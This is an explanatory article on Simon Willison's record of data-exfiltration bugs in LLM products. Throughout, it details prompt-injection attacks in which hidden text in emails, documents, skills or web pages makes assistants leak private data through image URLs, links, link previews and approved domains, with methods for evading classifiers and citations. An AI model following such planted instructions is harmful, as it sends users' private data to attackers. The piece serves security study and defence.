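# Simon Willison's record of data exfiltration bugs in commercial LLM products

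## What Willison tracks and how the leak works

Simon Willison is an independent software developer who co-created Django, a toolkit for building websites, and wrote Datasette, a tool for exploring and publishing data. He has kept a blog since 2002 (*About me*). Since April 2023 he has used it to collect reports of one kind of security flaw in products built on large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT. In a typical case, an outsider hides instructions in a web page, email or file, and an assistant that reads them sends the user's private data to the outsider. This unauthorized transfer of data is called exfiltration.

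The hidden text works through prompt injection, an attack in which a language model follows text from an untrusted source as if it were an instruction. On 11 September 2022 Riley Goodside posted experiments with GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Goodside had asked it to translate a sentence into French, but the sentence contained an order to write something else, and GPT-3 followed that order. The next day Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, argued that this was a security hole and proposed the name "prompt injection", which he went on to popularize. Others had found the same weakness independently. Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) records that the firm had reported it privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022.

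### Why a model confuses reading matter with instructions

A language model receives text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a translation app, for example, the developer writes an instruction, the app adds whatever the user typed, and the model receives both as a single string. The model predicts what comes next from the whole string, so an instruction in the user's text can steer the prediction just as the developer's can.

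Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older flaw in software that uses databases. A careless program builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed as a username. A visitor who types a command instead of a name can then delete a table. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the name separately, so that the database never runs the name as a command. In 2022 Willison hoped that model makers could offer something similar, but in April 2023 he added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current design of language models. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 warning from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argued that the comparison can mislead developers, because current models do not enforce any security boundary.

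Model makers use tags to try to help chat models tell instructions from other text. The tags mark each stretch of input as the developer's instructions, the user's message, the model's own reasoning or the output of a tool such as a web search. Training is meant to give each of these a different level of authority, so that a model can use information from a web page without following instructions in it. But the tags are in the same stream of tokens as everything else, and *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models infer a passage's role largely from how it sounds.

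The researchers trained probes, small classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activity which role it is assigning to each token. They used the same web prose under every tag, so the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. They then ran a conversation about gardening through the open model gpt-oss-20b. Removing or changing the tags made almost no difference to how the probes classified the reasoning passages. The average probability they gave these passages of being the model's own reasoning was 85 percent with the correct tags, 83 percent without any tags, and 85 percent when the whole conversation was tagged as the user's words.

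Ye and colleagues also tested data theft directly, making 1,000 attempts to get an agent (a model that can carry out tasks using tools such as a browser or command line) to give data away. The success rate rose from 2 percent where the probes measured the least confusion about roles to 70 percent where they measured the most. In another of their tests, though, ordinary injections on a web page succeeded at most 2 percent of the time against every model but one. The researchers suspect that this resistance comes mostly from models recognizing attacks they saw in training, which is little help against unfamiliar ones.

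People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, and Willison (2024) devoted a post to separating them. By his definitions, which *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, jailbreaking is an attempt to get past the safety filters built into a model, while prompt injection requires an application that joins a developer's trusted text to somebody else's untrusted text. The user is usually the attacker in a jailbreak but the victim in the leaks Willison collects. However, Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* points out that the standard catalogs of AI security risks from OWASP and MITRE class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. Willison's narrower definition is more useful for data leaks, because there is no obvious reason a filter that stops a model from explaining how to make a drug would also block an image at the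 end of an email summary.

Besides an injection, a leak requires an exfiltration channel, which is any feature that can carry data out, such as loading an image, opening a link or calling a web tool. An injection can do other damage without such a channel. In October 2024 the independent researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a web page could get Anthropic's Claude, operating a desktop computer, to download and run a program that gave an attacker control of the machine. Willison wrote that up as prompt injection and did not list it among the exfiltration attacks.

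### An image leak, step by step

Markdown images were the first leak channel to catch Willison's attention. Markdown is a plain-text notation that chat apps turn into formatted text. To show a picture, a model writes a short reference containing the picture's address, and the app fetches the picture from that address and displays it.

Marta runs a pub quiz and uses an AI assistant that can search her mailbox. Dov, a team captain, wants the answer to Friday's tie-break question. He emails Marta to register his team, and below his message he adds instructions for any AI assistant that might read it, in white text on a white background. The instructions are to look up the tie-break answer and end the summary with a picture from Dov's server, with the answer added to the end of the picture's address.

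That evening Marta asks the assistant to summarize the day's mail. The app places her request and Dov's email in the model's context, which is all the text the model works from. The model follows the planted lines and searches the mailbox, which adds to the context an older message in which Marta told the pub's landlord that the answer is "heron". The model writes an accurate summary and, underneath, an image reference with an address such as `pictures.example/dot.png?note=heron`. Websites routinely use the part after the question mark to send details to a server, such as the words someone typed into a search box.

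Nothing reaches Dov until Marta's app displays the answer. The app then requests the image from Dov's server, as it would any other image, and the request includes the whole address. The server records the request in its log, where Dov reads "heron". It returns a transparent image one pixel wide, so Marta sees only a correct summary of her mail.

This is a zero-click leak because Marta only asked for a summary. If the model had written a link instead of an image, the word would have reached Dov only if she clicked it, making it a one-click leak. In both cases, Dov never enters the mailbox or sees the summary. He gets only one line in a log, from which he also learns that Marta uses an assistant.

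In these leaks, the attacker supplies only some of the text the model reads. In the quiz case, Dov wrote one email, and the rest of the mailbox was Marta's. In Rehberger's demonstration in Google AI Studio, a site for trying out Google's models, the user uploads a folder of employee reviews, and an attacker has written only one of them. When Willison posted about the AI Studio leak on social media, a reader named Colby Russell mistakenly objected that there seemed to be no attack. Russell wrote that the malicious text came from the attacker, "but so did everything else", so the attacker must already have the data.

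Once Willison had explained this, Russell restated the scenario correctly and pointed out that the attacker has to expect the victim to give the poisoned text to an assistant. Willison agreed that this made the attack relatively unlikely to affect most people. He still thought it mattered because the fix, not loading images from outside domains, was so obvious. His concession fits an assistant connected to a mailbox much less well than a site where people upload files by hand, because an attacker can simply email the model, as Willison observes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*.

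### The tag and its sources

Willison collects these bugs under a tag, a label that gathers related blog posts on one page. He first wrote about a Markdown image leak, in ChatGPT, on 14 April 2023. On 16 June 2024, in a post about GitHub's coding assistant, he listed five earlier products with the same vulnerability and said he was now tracking them under the tag "markdown-exfiltration". He was still using that name in late January 2025, but by the middle of the year the tag had become ["exfiltration-attacks"]. By then he had also covered leaks through link previews, web forms and proposed code changes, none of which needs an image.

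Willison's listing showed 33 posts under the tag in mid-2025, 41 at the end of that year and 45 after an addition on 15 July 2026. The count was still 45 on 28 November 2026. The posts are sorted by subject below.

| Year | Posts | Reports of a flaw or fix | Talks, papers and commentary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 2024 | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| 2025 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 2026 (to November) | 4 | 4 | 0 |
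| Total | 45 | 30 | 15 |

Three of the 30 are borderline: a post on an academic technique for disguising attacks, one on the general danger of link previews, and an essay on instructions hidden in pictures. The yearly number of posts under the tag nearly doubled in 2025, but the whole increase was commentary. One post can also cover several bugs. In August 2025, Rehberger published a report every day on a range of AI tools, and Willison covered the series in a single post.

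Other people found nearly all the bugs Willison records. Rehberger is the most frequent source. About ten of the 45 posts are also tagged with his name, and Willison calls him "one of the most credible prompt injection researchers active today". Willison credits the security firm PromptArmor with finding leaks in Slack's assistant, Google's coding tool Antigravity and Anthropic's Claude Cowork, and credits PromptArmor and Kai Greshake jointly for one in the writing service Writer.com. Other reports come from Aim Labs, Noma Security, Zenity Labs, the makers of the Brave browser, and individuals such as Roman Samoilenko, who found the first ChatGPT image leak.

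Willison mostly summarizes bugs that others have found and compares them with earlier cases. A typical post explains in a few paragraphs where the planted text went in and how the data got out. He often reports the vendor's reply, and he has gone back to old posts to note a fix, as he did for Google's NotebookLM in April 2024. He occasionally runs a test himself. He also disputes the finders' framing. When Aim Labs coined a term for its attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, Willison answered that the pattern was not new and hardly needed a new name. He says the only money he has taken from a model maker was a payment from OpenAI for his time at a preview of GPT-5, though several of them give him early access to products.

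The result is a selection of cases rather than a complete count. Willison can write only about bugs that their finders publish, and vendors know of others that outsiders never hear about. Anthropic declined to pay Ayush Paul a bounty for reporting the Claude leak in the tag's July 2026 entry, saying it had already found the problem internally. Some published cases are missing too. The tag has no post on Tenable's *HackedGPT*, which describes several weaknesses in ChatGPT that expose private data.

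Willison's exfiltration tag does not cover all of his own posts on the subject. In September 2025 he described how Abi Raghuram had used a PDF to extract a client list through the search tool of Notion, a note-taking service. He filed that post under "lethal-trifecta", his name for the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally, and left off the exfiltration tag. He did the same in June 2026 with a post on an OpenAI setting designed to block exfiltration.

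The lack of new entries since July 2026 is therefore weak evidence that the leaks have stopped. Willison kept writing about prompt injection through August and September but did not use the exfiltration tag, even on a post about a paper that describes a new way to get a model to upload files to a remote server. The gap may partly reflect a real drop in leaks, since he said in June that training by the leading labs seemed to be making these attacks much harder.

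## Leaks through images, links and link previews

The quiz leak used an image. Images, links and link previews in chat apps can all carry private data to an attacker in the address of a web request. Displaying an image is enough to trigger the request, while a link has to be clicked. A link preview is the small box with a title and picture that appears under a link in Slack or Telegram, and the messaging app sends the request when it visits the page to build that box.

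The only equipment an attacker needs for any of these leaks is a web address whose visits they can log. Images are the easiest channel because the attacker doesn't have to persuade the user to do anything. An app's developer can block this channel by refusing to load images from outside domains. Links take more work because the user needs a reason to click, but they are harder to block without removing something people want. Link previews need no click, but they require an assistant that posts into a messaging app, and the assistant's developer can disable them.

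### Images

Roman Samoilenko, a software engineer, found the ChatGPT leak in late March 2023. Rehberger found it independently a few days later, as he recounts in *ChatGPT Plugins*. In *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version*, Samoilenko described an attack in which a visitor copies text from the attacker's website and a script on the page quietly adds instructions to the copy. When the visitor pastes it into ChatGPT, ChatGPT follows the instructions and leaks part of the conversation through an image. Samoilenko also got ChatGPT to attach such an image to its later answers, so that each new question went to the attacker's server too.

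The attack sometimes failed because ChatGPT's answers to the same planted text vary from one attempt to the next. Samoilenko found it easy to extract a user's questions or code but very difficult to extract passwords or API keys, which give programs access to online services. When ChatGPT was slow, the user might also notice the odd text as it appeared. Samoilenko still thought that OpenAI should stop ChatGPT from replying with images. OpenAI began to restrict them in December 2023, eight months after Willison wrote about the report.

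Attacks are easier against a product built to read other people's documents. Google's NotebookLM answers questions about files that the user uploads. In *Bobby Tables but with LLM Apps*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, Rehberger imagined a company uploading its customer list after one customer had typed instructions into the description field of their profile. When the user asked about that customer, NotebookLM displayed an image whose address contained another customer's email address and code. A second version took sales figures from a separate document, so controlling one field in one file was enough to reach the rest of what the user had uploaded.

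Rehberger reported this to Google on 4 December 2023. Google confirmed the flaw but had not fixed it 132 days later, when he published. The NotebookLM team then contacted him and had a fix in place within days, on 18 April 2024 according to Willison. The fix dealt with images. Rehberger had also advised Google not to show clickable links to arbitrary domains, but his update does not mention any change to links.

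He found the same leak in GitHub Copilot Chat, which answers questions about a programmer's code inside the editor VS Code. The instructions were in a source code file, and the image address included earlier parts of the conversation. According to the timeline in Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot Chat*, he reported the bug on 25 February 2024. GitHub replied in March that the bug was valid and that it was already tracking it, and confirmed a fix on 12 June.

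Rehberger thought that fix stopped Copilot Chat from displaying Markdown images at all, while Willison wrote that GitHub had blocked only images from untrusted domains. If Willison is right, any domain still allowed could be used to leak data. OECD's *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025) describes a later leak through an image proxy, a server that fetches pictures on an app's behalf. GitHub responded by turning off images in Copilot Chat.

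The Google AI Studio leak of August 2024 may have been an old bug that had returned. Rehberger had reported image leaks there before, and when he retested, Markdown images worked only occasionally. He writes in Embrace The Red's *Google AI Studio* that he had much more success asking for an image in HTML. He suspected that this route might have been open all along, because AI Studio had no Content Security Policy, which tells the browser which domains it may load images from. In his demonstration with employee reviews, the model wrote a separate image for each file, with a summary of up to 60 words in the image's URL, so an attacker isn't limited to what fits in one request. Rehberger also triggered the leak with text in the frames of a video.

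Phone apps sometimes stayed exposed when the website was safe. Willison noted that OpenAI's first fix for ChatGPT had not reached its iOS app, and on 17 December 2024 he quoted Rehberger's announcement that Anthropic had fixed an image leak in Claude's iOS app. Rehberger added that mobile apps often have this kind of leak too. One likely reason is that a website's Content Security Policy protects people who use the site in a browser, but a separate app needs its own protection.

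The attacker's instructions do not have to be readable either. The Imprompter paper of October 2024 used an automated search to find strings of apparent gibberish that work as instructions. One such string made Le Chat, the chatbot of the French company Mistral, collect personal details from a conversation and put them in an image address. A user who pasted it in could not tell what it did. In response, Mistral stopped loading outside images. In May 2025 the firm Legit Security showed that planted text could make GitLab Duo, the assistant of a site for storing and reviewing code, leak private source code through an image. GitLab also blocked images from outside domains.

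By 2026 the image could appear outside the assistant's own window. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork is an agent that works with a user's Microsoft email, chats and files. According to Microsoft's documentation, it asks permission before it sends an email or posts a message in Teams, the company's chat app. However, PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* reports that Cowork sends messages to the user's own account without approval, and that users cannot change this.

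In PromptArmor's demonstration, the user adds a "skill" found online, which is a file that tells the agent how to do a particular task. Five of its 81 lines are the attacker's. When the user asks for a review of the week's work, the agent looks up download links for recent documents. These links are "pre-authenticated", so anyone who has one can download the file without logging in. The agent puts the links into the addresses of images and sends the images to the user in a Teams message. The images load when the user opens the message, and the attacker can then fetch the files. Cowork's display of its actions never shows what the message contains.

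The attack worked in all five of PromptArmor's trials. When PromptArmor selected Claude Opus 4.7, the stronger of the two models available to Cowork's automatic setting, the agent searched more thoroughly and leaked more documents. An image filter in Cowork's chat window would not have stopped the attack, because the image loads in Teams or Outlook. Administrators can block downloads of sensitive files, but their users then cannot print those files or open them in Word or Excel. Willison (2026) cited the case as an example of what he called the biggest continuing challenge in designing agents, keeping attackers from using them to steal data.

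Researchers have kept finding problems with automatic loading. In May 2026 The Hacker News (2026) reported Permiso Security's finding that ChatGPT still fetched images whose addresses came from a web page it had just summarized. Permiso's main concern was phishing, in which an attacker tricks people with a fake message or page. An address that the page's author wrote in advance can reveal that somebody summarized the page, but it carries private data only if the model adds some. On 5 December 2026 Fadilpašić (2026) reported three similar methods of stealing data from Copilot users without a click, together called ReLeak, in *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*.

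### Links

An app that blocks outside images can still leak data through a link. Samoilenko's 2023 report included an attack in which ChatGPT wrote a link with the user's code in its address. In January 2024 Willison covered the same weakness in Amazon Q, an assistant for businesses, where planted text could make Q write a link containing the earlier conversation. Amazon stopped Q from writing links, and Willison noted that Microsoft 365 Chat apparently did the same. In August 2024 Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the security firm Zenity, demonstrated attacks on Microsoft Copilot at the Black Hat security conference, including one that used a link to send data out.

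The Slack AI case of the same month shows how an attacker can get around the need for a click. Slack is a workplace chat service organized into channels. Public channels are open to everyone in the company's workspace, and private ones only to their members. Slack AI answers questions by searching the messages the person asking is allowed to see, including those in public channels the person has never joined.

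PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* begins with a developer who has saved an API key in a private channel with no other members. The attacker has an account in the same workspace but cannot open that channel. They create a public channel, stay its only member, and post one message, which includes the name of the service the key belongs to. It contains instructions for the AI to answer with an error notice and a link, and to replace a placeholder word in the link's address with the key, so the attacker does not need to know the key.

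Later the developer asks Slack AI for the key. The search finds both the private message and the attacker's message, because both mention the service, and adds them to the model's context. Slack AI then responds that the message failed to load and offers a link labelled "click here to reauthenticate", which hides the real address. If the developer clicks, the request sends the key to the attacker's server. Rehberger had used nearly the same label four months earlier, in his NotebookLM post, as an example of a link that could mislead a user.

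The developer also has little chance of tracing the answer to its source. Slack AI is supposed to cite every message it draws on, but in this demonstration it cited only the developer's own message. The attacker's message did not appear on the first page of search results either. In a second demonstration, where the planted text produced an ordinary phishing link, Slack AI cited the attacker's channel. PromptArmor therefore concluded that the citations were inconsistent.

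PromptArmor reported this on 14 August 2024. After several exchanges, Slack replied on 19 August that the evidence was insufficient. It said the information in PromptArmor's video came from a public channel, which all members of a workspace can search, and that "This is intended behavior." Slack was right about public channels, but the attack targeted a key in a private channel that only the developer could read. The key leaked because Slack AI put it in the same context as the attacker's public message and followed that message when handling the key.

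PromptArmor praised the security team's quick replies and attributed the disagreement to prompt injection being new and widely misunderstood. It published on 20 August so that customers could change their settings. Willison (2024) was blunter, writing that Slack did not yet understand "the nature and severity of this problem". He considered the API key only an example, and thought the larger danger was that attackers could plant text in many places and use it to extract all kinds of private details.

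Slack changed course within a day. In a statement dated 21 August, Slack (2024) said that it had deployed a patch on 20 August and had no evidence of unauthorized access to customer data. It described the flaw as a way for someone with an existing account to "phish users for certain data" under very limited circumstances. The attacker did need an account and a click, but the link already contained the secret, so the victim did not have to type it into a fake page as in ordinary phishing. SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing* adds that Slack did not directly confirm that the patch covered PromptArmor's report, although the dates indicate that it almost certainly did.

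SC Media also got no answer about uploaded files. On the day of PromptArmor's report, Slack AI had begun to draw on documents as well as messages. PromptArmor thought it highly likely that an outsider without an account could now attack by hiding instructions in a PDF that an employee later uploaded. The firm had finished its tests before the change and did not try this.

### Link previews

Link previews can make a link like the one in the Slack AI attack leak data without a click. Slack calls the feature "unfurling" and applies it by default even to messages posted by apps, including chatbots. In August 2024 Rehberger warned that planted text could get a chatbot to post a link with private data in its address, and that Slack would visit the link immediately. Willison wrote that he had not thought of this method before.

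Embrace The Red's *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* includes a server log showing a request from Slack's link expander. Because the request comes from Slack and not the user's browser, a Content Security Policy in the browser has no effect on it. A developer whose app posts to Slack can prevent these automatic requests by setting `unfurl_links` and `unfurl_media` to false, but a user can still click the link.

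That leaves the decision to each developer, and many had apparently not made it by 2026. For *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps*, PromptArmor set up a website that recorded preview requests and invited people to test their own agents on it. OpenClaw, a popular agent that people can control through messaging apps, leaked data through Telegram in its default configuration. Users can prevent this by setting `linkPreview` to false. TechNadu's *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews* also lists Slack, Discord, and Microsoft Teams with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, among the affected platforms. Volunteers chose what to test, so PromptArmor's results show which combinations of agent and app are risky but not how common the problem is. PromptArmor asked messaging companies to let people turn off previews for a single chat or channel, which would protect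 conversations with an agent without removing previews elsewhere.

### How vendors responded

The table lists the month each case became public. Times run from the private report to the fix unless otherwise noted.

| Product | Date | Finder | Channel | Vendor response | Time to fix, where known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | April 2023 | Samoilenko; Rehberger independently | Image | Began restricting images in December 2023 | 8 months from publication to first fix |
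| Amazon Q | January 2024 | Not named by Willison | Link | Stopped writing links | – |
| NotebookLM | April 2024 | Rehberger | Image | Blocked the image leak | 136 days |
| GitHub Copilot Chat | June 2024 | Rehberger | Image | Blocked some or all images | 108 days |
| Google AI Studio | August 2024 | Rehberger | Image | Showed image tags as plain text | Within 24 hours of a public post |
| Microsoft Copilot | August 2024 | Bargury | Link | – | – |
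| Slack AI | August 2024 | PromptArmor | Link | Called it intended behavior, then patched | 6 days |
| Apps that post to Slack | August 2024 | Rehberger | Preview | Developers can turn previews off | – |
| Le Chat | October 2024 | Imprompter researchers | Image | Stopped loading outside images | – |
| Claude iOS app | December 2024 | Rehberger | Image | Fixed | – |
| Grok iOS app | December 2024 | Rehberger | Image | Closed as "Informational", then partly changed | Still leaking in January 2025 |
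| GitLab Duo | May 2025 | Legit Security | Image | Blocked outside images | – |
| OpenClaw on Telegram | 2026 | PromptArmor | Preview | Users can turn previews off | – |
| Copilot Cowork | May 2026 | PromptArmor | Image | – | – |

Several of these fixes came soon after publicity. Google left the NotebookLM leak open for more than four months, then closed it within days of Rehberger's post. When Google's security team gave him no date for an AI Studio fix, he tagged Google's Logan Kilpatrick on X, and the leak was fixed within 24 hours. Slack patched its leak on the day PromptArmor published. Researchers often publish because a vendor has stalled, which makes it more likely that a fix will follow publication, and GitHub fixed Copilot Chat before Rehberger's post. Still, the speed of the fixes that followed publicity suggests that the long waits had little to do with technical difficulty.

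xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, resisted longer. Rehberger, in *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, described an image leak in the iOS app of X, the social network that includes Grok. The web version was not affected. xAI first said that it could not reproduce the leak. A few weeks later his original demonstration stopped working, and he found a way around whatever had changed. Three other people who had agreed to take part reproduced the new version at the first try.

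xAI had begun to include each user's name, handle and region in the text that Grok receives with every conversation, so a leak could expose these details even if the user had typed nothing private. The attacker would also learn the user's IP address. With a single picture containing instructions, an attacker could have collected such details from many people if the picture spread widely on X. xAI told Rehberger that the leak had no practical impact and closed all his reports as "Informational". Willison wrote on 16 December 2024 that the company did not seem to be taking the problem seriously. The next day, he posted the news that Anthropic had fixed the same kind of leak.

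Within about two days of Rehberger's post, xAI made a change that kept the chat history and username out of the first image address. Grok still loaded images from outside servers, and Rehberger thought data might still escape later in a conversation. In January 2025, xAI released a separate Grok app for iOS with the same leak. Another team told xAI in June 2026 about a new attack that steals chats and personal information, and Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) found that the attack still worked on 20 August.

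## Vendor fixes: approved domains and checks on exact addresses

Blocking all outside images would end the image leak, but many products need to show some pictures or fetch some pages. Vendors have usually relied instead on an allow-list of domains to which the product may send requests. On a website, the list can be a Content Security Policy (CSP), the protection that Google AI Studio lacked. The site sends the policy with the page and the browser enforces it, so planted text that controls the model cannot change the policy.

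In 2023, Microsoft restricted Bing Chat, its AI search assistant, to loading images from four Bing addresses, which stopped an attack Rehberger had found. In that attack, a comment or advertisement on a web page could make Bing Chat send other data from the same page to his server. He reported the leak on 8 April. Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat* gives 15 June as the day he learned of the fix, though he has since dated it to May.

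Rehberger reported the same leak in Claude that July, and Anthropic chose a different fix. According to Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed*, the company took two weeks to replace automatic image loading with a "Show Image" button. Images from any domain could still leak data, but only after the user clicked the button.

An allow-list works only if no approved domain lets an outsider receive data or pass it on. A vendor can check this for four addresses it runs itself, but this is much harder for an entry like `*.google.com`, which covers every site whose name ends in `.google.com`.

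### Approved domains that outsiders could use

In late 2023 Google gave its chatbot Bard access to users' personal documents, and Rehberger attacked it through a Google Doc shared with the victim. Bard's content security policy (CSP) allowed images only from Google's own domains. But Google also runs Apps Script, a service that lets anyone write a small program and host it at `script.google.com`. A program there can record whatever arrives in a request, so an attacker could collect data through an approved domain. Google said it had fixed the problem. Willison wanted to know how the fix worked and how well it would stop variations of the attack.

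The writing service Writer.com had approved every address on CloudFront, an Amazon service that delivers files for other companies' websites. Any Amazon customer can get a CloudFront address. Greshake and PromptArmor hid instructions in white text on a web page. When a user asked Writer to summarize the page, Writer put text from the user's private files into the address of an image on CloudFront.

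They sent Writer's security team and its chief technology officer an explanation and a video on 29 November 2023. On 5 December Writer replied, "We do not consider this to be a security issue", saying that real customer accounts could not access any website. Willison called this a huge failure when he covered the leak on 15 December. Three days later he added that the leak appeared to be fixed and that he hoped Writer would publish details of its protections.

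In January 2026 Willison described a leak in the email app Superhuman that did not require the attacker to run a program. Superhuman's CSP allowed images from `docs.google.com`, which also hosts Google Forms. A form can accept answers in a web address, so a browser that loads the address as an image submits them. When a user asked for a summary of recent mail, one malicious email made Superhuman's AI send the contents of dozens of other emails, including financial, legal and medical ones, to the attacker's form. Superhuman treated the report as urgent and fixed the leak.

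Two days later Willison covered a case in which the approved domain belonged to the vendor. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, can send requests only to certain domains. One of them hosts Anthropic's API, the service through which other programs use Claude, which can also store files. PromptArmor's planted instructions included the attacker's API key and told the agent to use it to upload the user's files. The files went into the attacker's Anthropic account, where the attacker could download them. A list of approved domains cannot prevent this, because the user's account and the attacker's are at the same address.

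Long default lists are especially risky. In June 2025 Willison warned that any of the 71 domains on a default list for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, might allow data exfiltration. Two months later Rehberger found one that did. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) explains that the list included a Microsoft domain on which anyone can rent a server.

### A domain that forwarded requests, and one that had expired

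An approved domain can also leak data by forwarding it. Aim Labs used this in EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions from their company's email and files. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) presented the flaw as critical. Aim Labs reported it in January 2025, and Microsoft had released a fix by the time Willison wrote about it in June. Its number in the public catalog of vulnerabilities is CVE-2025-32711.

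The attacker sends the victim one email and waits for them to ask Copilot a work question. The email has to get past a classifier, a program meant to detect prompt injections. Aim Labs addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI, and the classifier let them through. Aim Labs also divided the email into sections on subjects that employees often ask about, such as taking leave, so that Copilot was likely to retrieve it. One line in the email told the "recipient" never to refer to it, which kept Copilot from citing it.

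Copilot filtered out links and images with outside addresses, but only if they were in the usual Markdown form. Markdown also lets writers put the address on a separate line, and the filter missed links and images written that way. The last obstacle was the Content Security Policy (CSP), which allowed images from any Microsoft Teams domain. One Teams service accepts a second web address inside its own and fetches whatever is there. Aim Labs put its server's address, with the stolen data attached, inside the Teams address.

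Willison called the Teams service an open redirect, while *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) called it a proxy. The second description explains the leak better because a proxy makes the second request itself, so the browser contacts only Teams, which the CSP allows. If the service were a redirect, the browser would also check the new address against the CSP.

ForcedLeak, which Sasi Levi and Noma Security reported in September 2025, was a bug in Agentforce, the AI agents in Salesforce's customer-management software. An attacker entered instructions in a public form for sales enquiries. When an employee later asked the AI about that enquiry, it collected the email addresses of other potential customers and put them in the address of an image. Salesforce's CSP still allowed images from `my-salesforce-cms.com`, a domain whose registration had expired. The researchers had registered it themselves,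 so the email addresses appeared in their server's log.

Salesforce corrected its CSP and then added Trusted URLs, which stops its agents from producing links to domains that are not on an allow-list. This covers leaks through links as well as images, but someone still has to notice when a listed domain changes hands.

### ChatGPT's series of fixes

OpenAI took longer than Microsoft or Anthropic to act on the image leak. Rehberger reported it by email in early 2023, when OpenAI had no bug bounty program, and he recalls that OpenAI showed little interest in fixing it. After Anthropic fixed the leak in Claude that July, he wrote that OpenAI had declined to do the same for ChatGPT.

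In December 2023 OpenAI introduced a check called `url_safe`. Before displaying an image, the ChatGPT website sent the image's address to OpenAI's servers to find out whether it was safe. Willison (2023), in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, called this "half-baked" because OpenAI had not blocked all outside images. He expected attackers to get past the check by hiding stolen data in file names or subdomains (the part of a web address before the main domain).

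OpenAI did not explain how the check decided what was safe, so Rehberger worked out parts of it by experiment. He presented ways around it at the Black Hat Europe conference in 2024, and in August 2025 he published another, which relied on ChatGPT accepting images from a Microsoft domain used for Azure cloud storage. Anyone can open a storage account there and turn on logging, so an attacker could use ordinary images to collect a victim's chat history and ChatGPT's saved memories about them. Writer had made the same mistake. OpenAI closed this route around the time he published.

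OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link*, published on 28 January 2026, describes how ChatGPT checks a link's exact address instead of relying on a list of trusted sites. OpenAI says it doesn't rely on such a list because many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere, and because a strict list produces so many warnings that people learn to click through them. OpenAI runs a web crawler, a program that finds and records public pages, that has no access to users' conversations or accounts. ChatGPT can automatically load any address the crawler has already recorded. For any other address, it either looks for a different site or warns the user before loading it.

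This would stop the leak in the pub quiz example. The crawler might have recorded Dov's image at `pictures.example/dot.png`, but it would not have seen the same address with `?note=heron` on the end, because the model had only just written it. This also avoids the problem with Google Forms and Azure, since the crawler would not have seen a new address on a famous domain either.

In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Rehberger called the rule a significant improvement but not a complete solution. He worried that some of OpenAI's own developers might not know about it and would build features without it. The 2023 check, for example, was missing from both the macOS and iOS apps. Two months after the January post, Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) reported a leak from another part of the product,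 the isolated environment where ChatGPT runs code. The environment had a hidden connection to the internet, and a single malicious prompt could send messages and uploaded files out through this connection.

### Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting, removes many of these connections. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it for business customers in February, and OpenAI extended it to personal accounts in June. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*, the mode turns off live browsing, agent mode, deep research, image retrieval, file downloads and network access in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace. A planted instruction in an uploaded file can still distort an answer, but it should not be able to send data out.

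Willison wrote on 5 June that this "looks really good to me". He liked that the limits appeared to be fixed rules rather than case-by-case decisions by an AI system, which an attacker can also trick. He also concluded from the setting's existence that ChatGPT does not robustly protect people who leave it off. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, replied that the setting was for people at higher risk, who would accept the loss of features.

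Check Point later found a way around Lockdown Mode, as The Hacker News reported on 5 November in *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026). ChatGPT can preview a web page whose code appears in a conversation. It runs the preview in a sandbox, a closed-off area that is supposed to have no outside connections without the user's consent. ChatGPT intercepted direct attempts to open a new window from the preview, but the sandbox's permissions still allowed pop-ups. Check Point placed another frame inside the page to reach a version of the pop-up function that ChatGPT had not modified. The new window opened outside the sandbox and could send data anywhere.

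An attacker could deliver the malicious page through a shared chat or a custom version of ChatGPT. In the desktop app, the data leaked without a click. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September. The flaw means that OpenAI had not applied fixed rules to every feature that could open a connection. But it was an ordinary programming error in one feature, so it doesn't undermine Willison's argument for such rules. By mid-November, Willison had not updated his June post to mention the bypass.

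### What an exact-address rule still leaks

A model that can visit only existing addresses can still leak data through its choice of which ones to visit. Rehberger described this method in 2023, and OpenAI acknowledges it. Suppose an attacker's website has 36 pages that the crawler has already recorded. The attacker plants text that assigns each page a different letter or digit. The model then spells out a secret by visiting the matching pages in order, and the attacker reads it from the server's log.

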